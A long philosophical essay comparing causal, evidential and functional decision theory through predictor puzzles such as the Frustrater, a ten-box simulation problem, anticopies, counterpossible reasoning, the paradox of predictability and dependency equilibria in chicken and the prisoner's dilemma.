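Going to either city dominates climbing the mountain. If Death is on Olympus, either city pays $1,000 and climbing pays $500. If he is in one of the cities, going to a city pays $0 or $1,000 and climbing loses $1. A CDT agent therefore never climbs, and dies in a city with $0. EDT and FDT agents climb and get $500. A causal decision theorist who accepts defecting against a twin can accept this result for the same reason. Climbing, like B in the mutual-benefit game, is a dominated act that turns out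 well because of what it is correlated with.

### The Frustrater

In Damascus, both options are hopeless. Spencer and Wells (2019), in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, devised a problem called the Frustrater, which adds a safe option. You may take box A, box B or an envelope that contains $40. A reliable predictor has divided $100 between the two boxes.

| | She predicted A | She predicted B | She predicted the envelope |
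|---|---|---|---|
| You take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| You take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| You take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

With a perfect predictor, an EDT agent expects nothing from either box and takes the envelope. If the predictor is right 90% of the time and her mistakes are split equally between the other two predictions, each box has an expected value of $7.50. An EDT agent still takes the envelope as long as the predictor is right more than about 47% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. An FDT agent also takes the envelope if the prediction depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure.

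A CDT agent that cares only about the average payoff never takes the envelope. The boxes contain $100 between them whatever the prediction was, so the agent must value at least one of them at $50 or more. Deliberating for longer doesn't help, because the more the agent expects to take the envelope, the more it expects to find $50 in each box. It ends up certain that it won't take the envelope and evenly divided between the boxes, which it values at $50 each. Against a perfect predictor, it then gets nothing.

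Spencer and Wells think taking the envelope is rational. They also defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so they can't just adopt EDT. They reject the dominance principle that usually supports two-boxing and instead offer an argument that links rational choice to guidance and to getting the most actual value.

### Is the envelope just a cautious choice?

Solomon thinks the envelope attracts people because it is safe. He draws on Lara Buchak's theory, which allows for risk aversion. To value an option, you start with its worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight. In ordinary expected-value reasoning, the weight is the probability of doing at least that well. A risk-averse agent uses a smaller weight, such as the square of that probability.

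Suppose a CDT agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected it to take the envelope, and a 25% chance for each box. A given box then has a 75% chance of containing at least $50 and a 25% chance of containing $100. Its risk-weighted value is

$50 × 0.75² + $50 × 0.25² = $31.25.

The envelope carries no risk, so it is still worth $40, and the agent takes it. Solomon concludes that the Frustrater poses no new problem for CDT. Causal decision theorists who think risk aversion is rational can recommend the envelope, and those who don't can treat its appeal as a familiar mistake.

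But the agent may not stick to this choice. If it becomes sure that it will take the envelope, and the predictor is right 90% of the time, each box has a risk-weighted value of $45.25, which gives the agent a reason to switch. Solomon calculates that the agent's beliefs settle when it is about 85% sure of taking the envelope and about 7% sure of taking each box, at which point it is indifferent between all three. He regards this as good enough, since taking the envelope is permissible and the agent will probably do it.

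He argues that to show the envelope is right whatever your attitude to risk, you would have to point out that people who take boxes usually leave with less than $40. Causal decision theorists already ignore that kind of evidence in Newcomb's problem, so they can consistently ignore it here too, though this won't persuade anyone who thinks the evidence matters in both cases.

Borchert and Spencer's variant in *Newcomb, Frustrated* makes it easier to test whether risk explains the envelope's appeal. In the Doubled Frustrater, the boxes contain $200 between them and the envelope still contains $40. Borchert and Spencer think this doesn't weaken the case for the envelope, since someone who takes a box will still find it empty.

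Doubling the money does matter to Solomon's agent. If you square the probabilities, as Solomon does, the risk-weighted values of the two boxes now add up to at least $100, whatever the agent believes about the prediction. At least one box is therefore worth $50 or more, so the agent never prefers the envelope. A more cautious agent, who cubed the probabilities, could still take it. But anyone less cautious than that who finds the envelope equally attractive in both versions must have some other reason for taking it, most obviously that the predictor is nearly always right.

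Solomon also applies his solution to Two Rooms, a sequel by Spencer. You get $35 if you enter one room and face the Frustrater if you enter the other. A risk-neutral CDT agent takes the $35 because it expects that in the second room it would choose a box and probably find it empty, although it could have taken the envelope there and got $40. Solomon argues that a risk-averse agent would enter the second room, because it would take the envelope.

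This works if the agent is sure that it will take the envelope. But suppose it thinks there is only an 85% chance that it will, as at Solomon's balance point, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. The second room then has a risk-weighted value of about $30, so the agent takes the $35.

### Two-boxing and the envelope

Borchert and Spencer argue that recommending both two-boxing in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater is harder than it looks. They combine the two problems by adding a fourth option, paying $20 for the envelope, to the Doubled Frustrater. If a second predictor foresaw that you would pay, she put an extra $40 in the envelope and in each box.

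With perfect predictors, you get nothing if you take a box, $40 if you take the envelope without paying and $60 if you pay for it. An EDT agent pays for the envelope. A CDT agent takes a box, because the better box always seems to be worth at least $60 more than the envelope.

Yet someone with both of Spencer and Wells's intuitions should apparently take the free envelope. Paying $20 for an envelope you could have for nothing is like leaving the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, and taking a box means letting the predictor frustrate you. A compromise that averages the values of CDT and EDT doesn't recommend the free envelope either. Whatever fixed weights you use, either paying for the envelope or taking a box has a higher average.

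FDT avoids the conflict by rejecting two-boxing. If both forecasts depend on an FDT agent's procedure, the agent pays the $20 for the same reason that it takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

### Ten boxes and a simulated stranger

FDT agents do well in these cases because they take account of predictors who model them. In another problem, this puts them at a disadvantage. The problem was aimed at timeless decision theory (TDT), a predecessor of FDT that Yudkowsky proposed in 2010, but it applies equally to FDT.

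A truthful predictor shows you ten numbered boxes and lets you take one. She has already simulated a TDT agent facing this problem and put $1,000,000 in the box it was least likely to take, leaving the others empty. If several boxes tied, she chose the lowest-numbered one.

A TDT agent has at most a 10% chance of winning. The prize is in the box the agent is least likely to choose, and because its probabilities for the ten boxes add up to 1, it chooses that box at most a tenth of the time. It does best by choosing every box with equal probability, in which case all ten boxes tie and the prize goes in box 1.

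A CDT agent can work all this out, take box 1 and win the million for certain. The TDT agent can work it out too, but if it took box 1, the simulated agent would have done the same and the prize would be in another box. With a hundred boxes, the TDT agent would win only 1% of the time, while the CDT agent would still win every time.

The CDT agent's advantage depends on how the predictor breaks ties. If she broke them at random, nobody could work out where the prize was, and every agent would win 10% of the time. The same would be true, or very nearly, if she counted how often the simulated agent took each box, because chance would then decide which box it took least often.

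### Is the ten-box problem fair?

People disagree about whether this is a fair test of a decision theory. A predictor who withheld money from anyone using TDT would be unfair. In the exchange published by MIRI, Soares sets such problems aside because one can invent a similar problem to punish any theory. He regards Death in Damascus and Newcomb's problem as fair because the outcome in each depends on what agents do.

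The ten-box problem seems to pass this test. Anyone who takes box 1 gets the million, regardless of how they decided to take it. One-boxers ask defenders of CDT why they aren't rich, and defenders of CDT can therefore ask TDT agents the same question here. A TDT agent would find it awkward to reply that the million was never available to it, because two-boxers say much the same about Newcomb's problem.

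The objection to the problem is that the two agents are not in the same position. The predictor has modelled the TDT agent's procedure, whereas the CDT agent is betting on what the predictor learned about someone else. Changing which agent the predictor simulates gives a version of the problem against any theory. If the predictor simulated whoever was playing, no agent could win more than 10% of the time, and an agent that always chose the same box would never win.

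This objection seems right when the aim is to compare theories. A fair comparison should make each player's payoff depend on that player's acts and on predictions of those acts, and the ten-box problem does this only for the TDT agent. But an unfair problem can still arise. If most people chose escape routes by the same procedure, for example, guards could study it and watch the usual exits, and anyone who thought differently would get away more easily.

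One suggestion is to make TDT agents slightly different from each other, for example by giving each one a random bit. Agents with a 0 would take box 1, and agents with a 1 would take box 2. If the predictor simulated only one kind of agent, she would put the prize in the box that the other kind takes. Each player would then have an even chance of winning, instead of one in ten. But if she simulated both kinds equally often, she would put the prize in box 3, and they would all lose.

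### When the predictor punishes randomising

Randomizing helps in all these problems if the predictor can't foresee the result. In the Frustrater, tossing a coin to choose between the boxes is worth $50 whatever she predicted, because the boxes always contain $100 between them. EDT and FDT agents therefore prefer tossing the coin to taking the envelope, and would pay up to $10 to do so. A risk-neutral CDT agent won't pay for the coin, since one of the boxes seems to be worth at least $50. On Olympus, tossing a free coin to choose between the two cities would be worth $500, the same as climbing.

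Armendt warns against claiming to solve a decision problem by adding options to it, and a predictor can in any case take away the option of randomising. He describes a version by Paul Weirich in which Death knows if you randomise, abandons his appointment book and finds you wherever you are. Randomising now causes your death, so CDT, EDT and FDT all advise against it. If the journey costs $1, EDT and FDT agents go back to staying in Damascus. A CDT agent still has an unstable choice between the cities, and can no longer escape it by randomising, which Harper recommended in Richter's game.

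The Frustrater could punish randomising in advance, by leaving both boxes empty if she foresees a coin toss. If she and the other predictors always detect randomising, and the journey and the coin are free, the best average winnings for an agent whom they model are as follows. (In the ten-box problem, the predictor withholds the prize if the simulated agent randomises.)

| | No chance device | Unpredictable device | Predictor punishes its use |
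|---|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus | $0 | $500 | $0 |
| The Frustrater | $40 | $50 | $40 |
| Ten boxes | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |

How often the predictor must detect randomising to make it a bad choice depends on your other options. In Damascus, a coin that costs $1 is worth buying unless Death detects more than 99.8% of the people who use one, because the alternative is certain death. In the Frustrater, tossing a free coin is worse than taking the envelope if the predictor detects more than 20% of those who toss one.

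A CDT agent treats the Frustrater's punishment differently from Weirich's, because the boxes are already full or empty when it chooses. It has no reason to avoid the coin in particular, since a toss is worth the average of the two boxes. But if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that both boxes are empty, and otherwise has no idea which one holds more, it takes the envelope even if it is risk-neutral.

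## A calculator that reverses the sign: what makes a choice depend on yours

Most of the advice for FDT agents in the earlier cases applied only if the other party's choice depended on the output of the agent's own procedure. In the mutual-benefit game, you get $1,000 for doing A and $1,000,000 if the other party does A. An FDT agent facing a perfect anticopy in this game does B only if it thinks the anticopy's choice depends on its own procedure's output. It therefore matters what must be true of two procedures for one party's choice to depend on the other's in FDT's sense.

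### The foreign calculator

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate subjunctive dependence with two calculators computing the same function. A cosmic ray might cause an error in one of them, but its display would still be good evidence about the other. The calculators don't need a common history either, since aliens could have discovered arithmetic independently. But mere resemblance doesn't create subjunctive dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

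In all these examples of dependence, the outputs match. Soares and Levinstein describe the relation as one in which several implementations of a function have "identical results", but an anticopy's result always differs from the original's.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't and omits it whenever ours shows one. Whether it runs the same algorithm as ours depends on what the sign means there. If the sign means what it means here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and displays its negative, so the algorithms differ. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the algorithms are the same and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about what the two physical processes compute, beyond how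 people read their displays.

He concludes that FDT gives no definite advice even in Newcomb's problem, because whether the predictor's simulation runs your algorithm depends on how you interpret the simulation. The difficulty is more obvious with an anticopy, which is a foreign calculator with two buttons. If reversing the answer produces a different algorithm, and dependence requires the same one, then FDT has to treat an anticopy like the smoking lesion, and an FDT agent would do A and get $1,000. That would be strange, because renaming one player's options can turn a copy into an anticopy without changing what anybody does.

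### Computing the answer and then reversing it

One answer is that the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then negates the result. If 2 + 2 came to 5, our calculator would show 5 and the foreign one −5, so both displays depend on the sum.

FDT doesn't depend on which calculator we describe as having the extra step. We could say that ours works out the negative sum and then drops the sign, and the two displays would still vary together in the same way. An agent only needs to know what the other party will do for each output of its own procedure.

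FDT's formula also covers a party who does the opposite of what you do. It uses the probability that the other party does *b* if your procedure returns *a*, and *b* need not be the same as *a*. In Yudkowsky and Soares's own model of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is wrong in 1% of cases, where she forecasts two-boxing for a one-boxer and one-boxing for a two-boxer. If you raise the 1% to 100%, the predictor is always wrong, and the formula still works. The phrase "computing the same function" therefore describes a narrower condition than FDT requires.

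A commenter on MacAskill's essay replies that the two calculators are isomorphic, so we don't need to ask whether they are strictly "the same". Suppose a predictor simulates you in French. You can compare the outcome in which you say "one box" and the simulation says "une boîte" with the outcome in which you say "two boxes" and it says "deux boîtes". The commenter chooses this translation because it matters for the money. You and the simulation may also differ in weight and speed, but those differences don't affect how much you receive.

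*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) turns this reply into a definition. Two functions f and g are isomorphic if there are invertible maps φ and ψ, one relabelling the inputs and the other the outputs, such that

g(φ(x)) = ψ(f(x)) for every input x.

For the calculators, φ leaves the sum alone and ψ changes the sign. For an anticopy, ψ swaps A and B.

This definition is too broad on its own. Suppose you have chosen A in every game so far, and a stranger has chosen B in every game because he likes the letter. Swapping A and B translates your choices into his perfectly, although he would have chosen B whatever you did. The calculators are a better example because one translation rule has to work for every sum anyone enters.

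MacAskill has a similar worry about computation in general. On most accounts, what a physical process computes depends on how its states are mapped to a computation, and many mappings are possible. Part of the US economy might happen to be isomorphic to your decision procedure. If you suppose that your procedure returns something else, you might then have to suppose that the economy is different too, even though the economy is plainly irrelevant to your choice. A commenter who defends FDT agrees that a successful account shouldn't have this consequence, and regards the problem as one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

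*Pragmatic FDT* handles doubtful cases by assigning a probability that the world responds as a proposed isomorphism implies. Otherwise, the world behaves as CDT assumes. The agent acts on the isomorphism only if doing so has a higher expected value than the act CDT recommends. This method doesn't specify where the probability should come from, but it lets an agent act without first settling what computation is.

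### Working out one answer from the other

The dispute resumed in June 2026 with a post called *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The post quotes MacAskill's calculator example and adds a harder case, in which the other party is similar to you but not the same, like a brother. It argues that nothing could settle whether his procedure would have returned something else if yours had, because the answer depends on how one mathematical function would change if another did something mathematically impossible.

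An obvious repair is to ask what you would expect the other party to do if you learned your own procedure's output. One objection is that this turns FDT into a version of EDT, which advises you not to smoke in the lesion case. Counting only correlations with other algorithms wouldn't help, because the case could include a program that detects the lesion, damages the person's health and makes them more likely to smoke.

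One commenter answers that the calculators do run the same algorithm in the sense that matters, because knowing what one shows helps you work out what the other shows. This test may seem empty for calculators, since we already know what both will show, and the commenter admits that it works only for programs hard enough to run that a shortcut is useful. But your own procedure always meets that condition while you are deliberating, because you don't yet know what you will do.

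The commenter denies that this relies on statistics, and gives an example in which you are in a red room and your twin is in a blue one. Your program is written in C, and his in a language that differs only in swapping capital and small letters. Suppose your program cooperates. If you exchange "red" and "blue" throughout the record of that computation, you get a valid computation for the blue room. You can also prove that translating between the languages never changes what a program does. So his program cooperates too, and you can conclude this without observing how often the two of you agree.

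The argument works just as well for an anticopy. If a line at the end of your twin's program swaps his answer, you can prove that he defects when you cooperate. No such proof exists for the lesion, because you can't deduce the state of your arteries from your program's output. You also can't deduce what the lesion-detecting program will do, since its result depends on the lesion.

This seems to me the best reply, but it only covers other parties whose programs you know something about, so it doesn't tell you what to expect from your brother. Another commenter argues that causal graphs also have unclear foundations, because the usual definitions of an intervention are somewhat circular. That may be right, but experimenters can at least assign a drug at random and see what happens, whereas nobody can assign a different output to a mathematical function.

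### Supposing that a function returns something else

If your procedure is a fixed function that returns A, supposing that it returns B means supposing something mathematically false. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossible supposition a counterpossible.

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz published the objections he had made as a referee of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. One is that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, which is why proof by contradiction works. Suppose FDT in fact recommends A against an anticopy. It would then be true both that the anticopy would have done A if FDT had recommended B, and that it would have done B.

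Schwarz next objects that the supposition makes the agent's beliefs break the ordinary rules of probability. The agent presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. Those axioms imply that the function doesn't return B, but the agent is now certain that it does. Schwarz also asks whether the function's answers in other problems change too. If they can, FDT might recommend an act in this game because of the benefits of a different act in another.

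Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. That is a fair answer for an agent that hasn't worked out what it will do, but it is less helpful once the agent has proved that it will do A and asks what would have happened if it had done B.

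Schwarz suggests avoiding the impossibility by supposing that you are the kind of agent who chooses B in this problem. That could have been true, since some possible agents do choose B. Kocurek favours CDT, but he develops this suggestion in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. "My decision procedure" can mean the particular function I in fact run, or whichever function I might have run. On the second meaning, my procedure could have returned B, because I could have run a different function. Kocurek argues that this is the relevant meaning for most people, who don't know what function describes their decisions. The impossible supposition arises only for agents who are certain which function they run and would remain certain whatever it returned. He thinks this may be true of some artificial agents with access to their own source code.

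Schwarz says this reading still gives FDT's usual advice in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. In Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, the forecast comes from examining you, so it would have been different if you had been a different kind of agent. The two readings can disagree when the other party has never examined you. Suppose a stranger has learned FDT from a book and always does the opposite of what it recommends. If FDT itself had recommended B, he would have done A. But if you had merely been an agent who does B, FDT's recommendation would have been the same, and so would the stranger's choice. An FDT agent who makes the impossible supposition does B in the mutual-benefit game, while one who makes Schwarz's supposition does A.

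The impossible supposition may not give the better advice. Schwarz describes someone who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he greatly values existing. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, which makes him miserable. If he supposes only that *he* is the kind of person who doesn't have children, his father's choice stays as it was and he can do what is best for him. But supposing a change only in yourself would also leave fixed the choice of a twin who runs your procedure without being modelled on you, and cooperating with such a twin is one of the main attractions of FDT.

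Kocurek also thinks the impossible supposition can be justified for agents who do need it. He treats an agent who supposes something impossible as trying out a different interpretation of its own terms. For instance, the agent might read "not" in a non-standard way that lets it accept both a sentence and what it calls the sentence's negation. A theorist describing the agent still uses "not" in the ordinary sense and assigns probabilities that obey the ordinary rules. To find out what an anticopy would do if the function returned B, the agent looks at interpretations on which the function does return B and checks what the anticopy does on them.

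Kocurek acknowledges that his account is incomplete, because the agent must consider only reasonable interpretations, and what is reasonable depends on the context. With an anticopy, you want to reinterpret the function but keep the meaning of "reverse" fixed. If you reinterpreted "reverse" as well, you and the anticopy might both do B. This resembles MacAskill's problem of how to read the minus sign, so Kocurek's method may answer Schwarz's objection about probabilities without settling what an anticopy would do.

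### A stranger who has always done the opposite

You may know that someone's choices are the opposite of yours long before you know why. Suppose you have played the mutual-benefit game twenty times with a stranger who did the opposite of you every time. How you should play the next game depends on why the stranger did so.

He may have a good model of you, run it before each game, and reverse its output. This gives the following graph.

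```
          F: output of your procedure
              /              \
            same           reversed
            /                  \
           v                    v
       your act          stranger's act
            \                  /
             v                v
               your winnings
```

The arrow marked "reversed" turns A into B and B into A. Under CDT, you change "your act" and follow the arrows forward. No path of arrows leads from it to the stranger's act, so a CDT agent does A. Under FDT, you change F, which changes both acts, so B brings $1,000,000 and A brings $1,000. An EDT agent calculates the same two amounts, because its act is evidence about F and therefore about the stranger's act.

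A shared cause may also make you and the stranger tend to choose differently. Suppose the organisers have two drinks, one that makes people lean towards A and one that makes them lean towards B. Before each game they toss a coin to decide which of you gets which drink, and neither of you can tell which is which.

```
 F: output of           C: organisers' coin
 your procedure          /              \
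        \           heads: A         heads: B
         \             /                  \
          v           v                    v
             your act               stranger's act
                  \                      /
                   v                    v
                       your winnings
```

The reversing link now starts from the coin. Changing F affects your act but not the stranger's, so an FDT agent does A, as a CDT agent does. An EDT agent who trusts the record does B, because doing B suggests that it had the B drink and that the stranger had the A drink. (As with the smoking lesion, EDT gives the same advice as CDT if you can already feel which way you are leaning.)

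An EDT agent may not trust the record for long. If it does B no matter what it has drunk, the stranger does A only half the time, and the agent averages $500,000. An agent who always does A averages $501,000. After enough games, the EDT agent will see that the match rate is now about 0.5 and switch to A. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly object to the smoking lesion problem because, if EDT agents never smoke, smoking and the lesion are not correlated among EDT agents. They think the problem is so confused that philosophers should abandon it.

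They prefer a case in which a cosmic ray very occasionally makes an agent do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. She may take $1 or $100, and if a ray has hit her she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she believes she almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be strong evidence of a ray, so an EDT agent takes the $1, which keeps her belief true. CDT and FDT agents take the $100. As with the drinks, the EDT agent chooses badly because she relies on a correlation that would disappear if she chose differently.

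The remaining explanation is that the stranger always does B and the record is a coincidence. If so, you must have done A in all twenty games. If you believe this explanation, all three theories recommend A, since you get $1,000 for doing A and nothing for doing B.

| Why the stranger has differed from you | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| He computes your choice and reverses it | A: $1,000 | B: $1,000,000 | B: $1,000,000 |
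| The drinks push you apart | A: $501,000 on average | B, if it trusts the record: $500,000 on average | A: $501,000 on average |
| He always does B | A: $1,000 | A: $1,000 | A: $1,000 |

An FDT agent may not know which explanation is true. Let w be its probability that the stranger computes its choice and reverses it. Doing B gains the agent $999,000 if the stranger does this and costs it $1,000 otherwise, so B is better whenever w is above 0.001. In general, w has to be higher than the small prize divided by the large one. If the large prize were only $2,000, w would have to be above 0.5.

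This helps with another of MacAskill's objections, that it is arbitrary for FDT to treat a lesion and a predictor differently when one can gradually become the other. Suppose the stranger has no drink himself, but sees which one the organisers gave you and does the opposite of what it favours. He is predicting you from your drink, not your procedure, so an FDT agent should still do A. Now suppose he also studies your habits, then your favourite arguments, until his notes amount to a working model of you. At some point, a tiny addition to the notes changes what an FDT agent should do from A to B.

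Commenters reply that good advice often changes abruptly. If one hotel's price rises slowly, eventually a one-penny increase makes you choose the other hotel. The comparison works if w rises gradually as the stranger's notes improve, since the expected values of A and B then change gradually too. It doesn't work if there is a sharp line between having a model of someone and merely having notes, but FDT doesn't seem to need such a line.

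You can also test the explanations by doing B in the next ten games, however you feel. If the stranger is computing your choice, he will do A every time, as long as his model includes your new plan. If the drinks were responsible, he will do A about half the time, and the chance that he does A in all ten games is 1 in 1,024. If he always does B, he will do B in all ten games, and the test will cost you $10,000.

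*Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* (2020) suggests a criterion of this kind. A prediction depends on you, in FDT's sense, to the extent that it relies on correlations you couldn't destroy by choosing different source code for yourself. People can't rewrite themselves so freely, but deciding to do B ten times in a row is a modest change of the same sort. Unless its choices now could affect what the stranger does later, a CDT agent has no reason to run the test, because it would go on doing A whatever the result.

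## Two agents who each try to do the opposite

A stranger can use a model of you to predict your choice and do the opposite, as long as you choose without predicting his. If you also predict his choice and respond to it, your rule for choosing may conflict with his.

Suppose two players each choose A or B, and the second always does the opposite of the first. The first player's choice can depend on the second's in only four ways. The table shows which pairs of choices satisfy both players' rules, with the first player's choice written first. The last column shows which pairs would be possible if the second player were a copy.

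| First player's rule | Second player is an anticopy | Second player is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Always do A | A, B | A, A |
| Always do B | B, A | B, B |
| Do the same as the second player | None | A, A or B, B |
| Do the opposite of the second player | A, B or B, A | None |

If the first player's choice is fixed, her anticopy can do the opposite. If her rule is to match him, however, no pair of choices satisfies both rules. When she does A, he does B, so her rule requires B, but if she does B, he does A. At least one of them must therefore fail to follow their rule. If her rule is also to differ, either mismatched pair satisfies both rules, and something other than the rules has to determine which one occurs.

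*Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (Gibbard 1992) gives an example based on *ampeh*, a Ghanaian game in which two girls clap and then jump on one foot. One tries to land on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid this. In the example, two robots play the game, and each can read the other's program. If both could predict each other in time, their feet would have to both match and differ, which is impossible. So at least one robot can't finish its prediction in time, even though it has all the information it needs.

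### Telling someone what he will do

The impossible pair in the table is also the source of a puzzle called the paradox of predictability. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, begins with forecasts that turn out false because people learn of them. For example, an insurance agent turns down a driver with a bad record, and the driver takes more care after seeing that the agent expects another accident. Scriven then turns to people who care more about proving a forecast wrong than about which option they end up with.

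Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce the puzzle to an equation. A predictor writes down a forecast P of someone's act A, where each is 0 or 1, and shows it to him before he acts. The forecast is correct if P = A. But he has resolved to do the opposite, so A = not-P. A correct forecast would therefore require P = not-P, which is impossible. This result doesn't depend on free will, since a computer that outputs 1 when it reads 0, and 0 when it reads 1, would also make a correct forecast impossible.

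If she writes 0 whenever she can't find a solution, he does 1. She can work this out in advance but can't use this knowledge, because if she wrote 1, he would do 0. An observer outside the universe could forecast the whole episode correctly, because the observer's forecast would not be among the causes of the act.

The defier is an anticopy of the forecast he reads. Rummens and Cuypers contrast him with a fatalist, who does whatever is forecast and is therefore a copy of the forecast. An accurate predictor can show her forecasts to a fatalist but not to a defier, who would make them wrong. The reverse is true of a predictor who is always wrong, because a fatalist would make her forecasts right.

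A defier with two options can't defy two predictors who disagree. More generally, Scriven points out that someone with n options can falsify at most n − 1 predictors. For the same reason, three players with two options each can't all be anticopies of one another. If Ann always differs from Bob, and Bob always differs from Carol, then Ann and Carol always match.

### Defying a secret forecast

Scriven thought the predictor could fail even if she kept her forecast secret. Suppose the defier knows what information she has, and it implies that he will choose a certain option. He can draw the same conclusion and choose something else, so her information must imply a false forecast or none at all. With two options, he could falsify half of her forecasts by tossing a coin, and all of them by replicating her reasoning.

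Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, reply that Scriven assumes both people can finish calculating. To predict the defier, the predictor has to work out the result of his calculation, which is itself about hers. The more either of them calculates, the more the other has to. For any given defier, there could be a predictor who calculates enough to predict him, and for any given predictor, there could be a defier who calculates enough to replicate her forecast. It doesn't follow that there could be a pair who both finish against each other. Such a pair would lead to an impossible result, which Lewis and Richardson take as a good reason to think there couldn't be one.

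They also explain why it doesn't help her to make a forecast and then reverse it. The defier replicates her final forecast, however many times she has reversed it.

Their reply seems right, and it also limits anticopies that work by prediction. Such an anticopy must be able to finish a calculation about you, so you can't also finish one about it and use the result to match it. But the reply doesn't help a predictor who announces her forecast, because the defier only has to read it. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, points out that she may have the correct forecast in her memory but can't reveal it without making it false.

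Some philosophers have used the paradox to argue that determinism leaves room for free will. Syrakos (2024) disputes this conclusion in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*. The limits on anticopies don't depend on who is right.

### A transparent box

In Newcomb's problem, box B is opaque, so the player can't see what the predictor has forecast. Suppose box B is transparent instead, and the predictor still puts the million in it if and only if she predicts that the player will take only box B. A contrary player takes only box B if he sees that it is empty, and both boxes if he sees the million.

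If she is always right, neither state of the box is possible. If box B is full, he takes both boxes, so she must have predicted this and left it empty. If box B is empty, he takes only that box, so she must have predicted this and filled it.

An always-wrong predictor could play against him. If she predicts he will take only box B, she fills it, and he takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If she predicts he will take both, she leaves box B empty, and he takes only that box and gets nothing. She is wrong either way, and the rules don't determine which of these happens.

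An accurate predictor can avoid the conflict by forecasting what the contrary player *would* do if he saw the million in box B, and filling the box only if he would then leave the $1,000. He would take both boxes, so she leaves box B empty, and he takes only the empty box. Her forecast is correct, even though he never sees the million.

### When both players expect a mismatch

A device can reverse your choice regardless of what it wins, but a player who considers his own winnings will find it much harder to be your anticopy.

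Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma each believe the other is an anticopy. Each defects, expecting $1,001,000. Since they made the same choice, both beliefs were false, and they get $1,000 each. In the mutual-benefit game, the same belief leads two EDT agents to do B, and both get nothing. Two CDT agents would do A and get $1,001,000 each. This is hardly an argument for CDT, because the EDT agents would also have done A if they had known their choices would match.

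The same problem arises whenever the players have the same payoffs and care which way they differ. A player who is certain of a mismatch compares only two outcomes, one in which she does A and the other player does B, and one in which she does B and he does A. He makes the same comparison from his side, so they choose the same act. Both could be right about the mismatch if one wanted to be the one doing A and the other wanted to be the one doing B, or if they were indifferent, as in Richter's game, where either mismatch pays 100 euros. But if they were indifferent, neither could use this reasoning to choose an act.

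The mistake is more dangerous in chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 2 | 1 |
| You go straight | 4 | −10 |

An EDT agent values swerving at 1 + q and going straight at 4 − 14q, where q is the match rate. It therefore goes straight only if q is below 0.2. Against a perfect anticopy, it goes straight and gets 4. But if two EDT agents each think that the other is an anticopy, they both go straight and get −10. If they know that they are copies, they both swerve and get 2.

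A CDT agent's choice depends on its probability p that the other driver will swerve. Swerving is worth 1 + p and going straight is worth 14p − 10, so the agent swerves if p is below 11/13, or about 0.846. If both drivers independently swerve with probability 11/13, each gets about 1.85 on average.

Gibbard describes how two drivers can end up in the same crash without starting from a belief in anticopies. The best reply to a driver who goes straight is to swerve, and the best reply to one who swerves is to go straight. So if you assume that the other driver will foresee what you do and make the best reply, you are treating him as an anticopy. Two drivers who reason like this both go straight.

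Gibbard attributes the error to confusing two conditionals. If the other driver knows what is rational and expects you to do it, you can accept that *if you are going to go straight, he expects you to*. It doesn't follow that *if you were to go straight, he would have expected it*. Gibbard compares this to someone slow but reliable at arithmetic who has won prizes of $58 and $67, and can collect them only by marking the correct total on a multiple-choice test. He knows that if he concludes the total is $130, then it is $130. But wanting the extra $5 doesn't give him a reason to mark $130.

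Gibbard defends using the second kind of conditional in decisions, as CDT does. But an EDT agent needn't mark $130 either. The man's answers are evidence about the total because he works them out by adding, and an answer he chose for its size would not be evidence. A record of mismatches in chicken can stop being useful evidence in the same way. It may show that two drivers usually differ, but not that they will still differ once both have studied the record and decided to go straight.

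### Dependency equilibria

A belief about how two choices are related is reliable only if it remains true when both players act on it. A Nash equilibrium meets this requirement for independent choices. *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) extends the idea to choices that may depend on each other.

Spohn begins with a probability for each cell of the payoff table. From these, each player calculates the expected payoff of each act, *given* that she does it, as in EDT. The probabilities form a dependency equilibrium if every act that a player might do is at least as good, by this measure, as her other acts. (For acts with zero probability, Spohn considers what happens as a small positive probability shrinks to zero.)

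In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Other dependency equilibria mix several outcomes. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, for example, suppose both players cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the two mismatches has probability 1/8. Someone who cooperates then has a 3/4 chance of facing a cooperator, for an expected payoff of 1.5. Someone who defects has a 1/4 chance of facing a cooperator, and the expected payoff is also 1.5. The players match 75% of the time, the rate at which an EDT agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

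Two players who always differ can't be in a dependency equilibrium here. One of them must cooperate at least sometimes, and she gets nothing when she does, although defecting would get her at least 1. In every equilibrium Spohn gives for this game, the players make the same choice at least two-thirds of the time.

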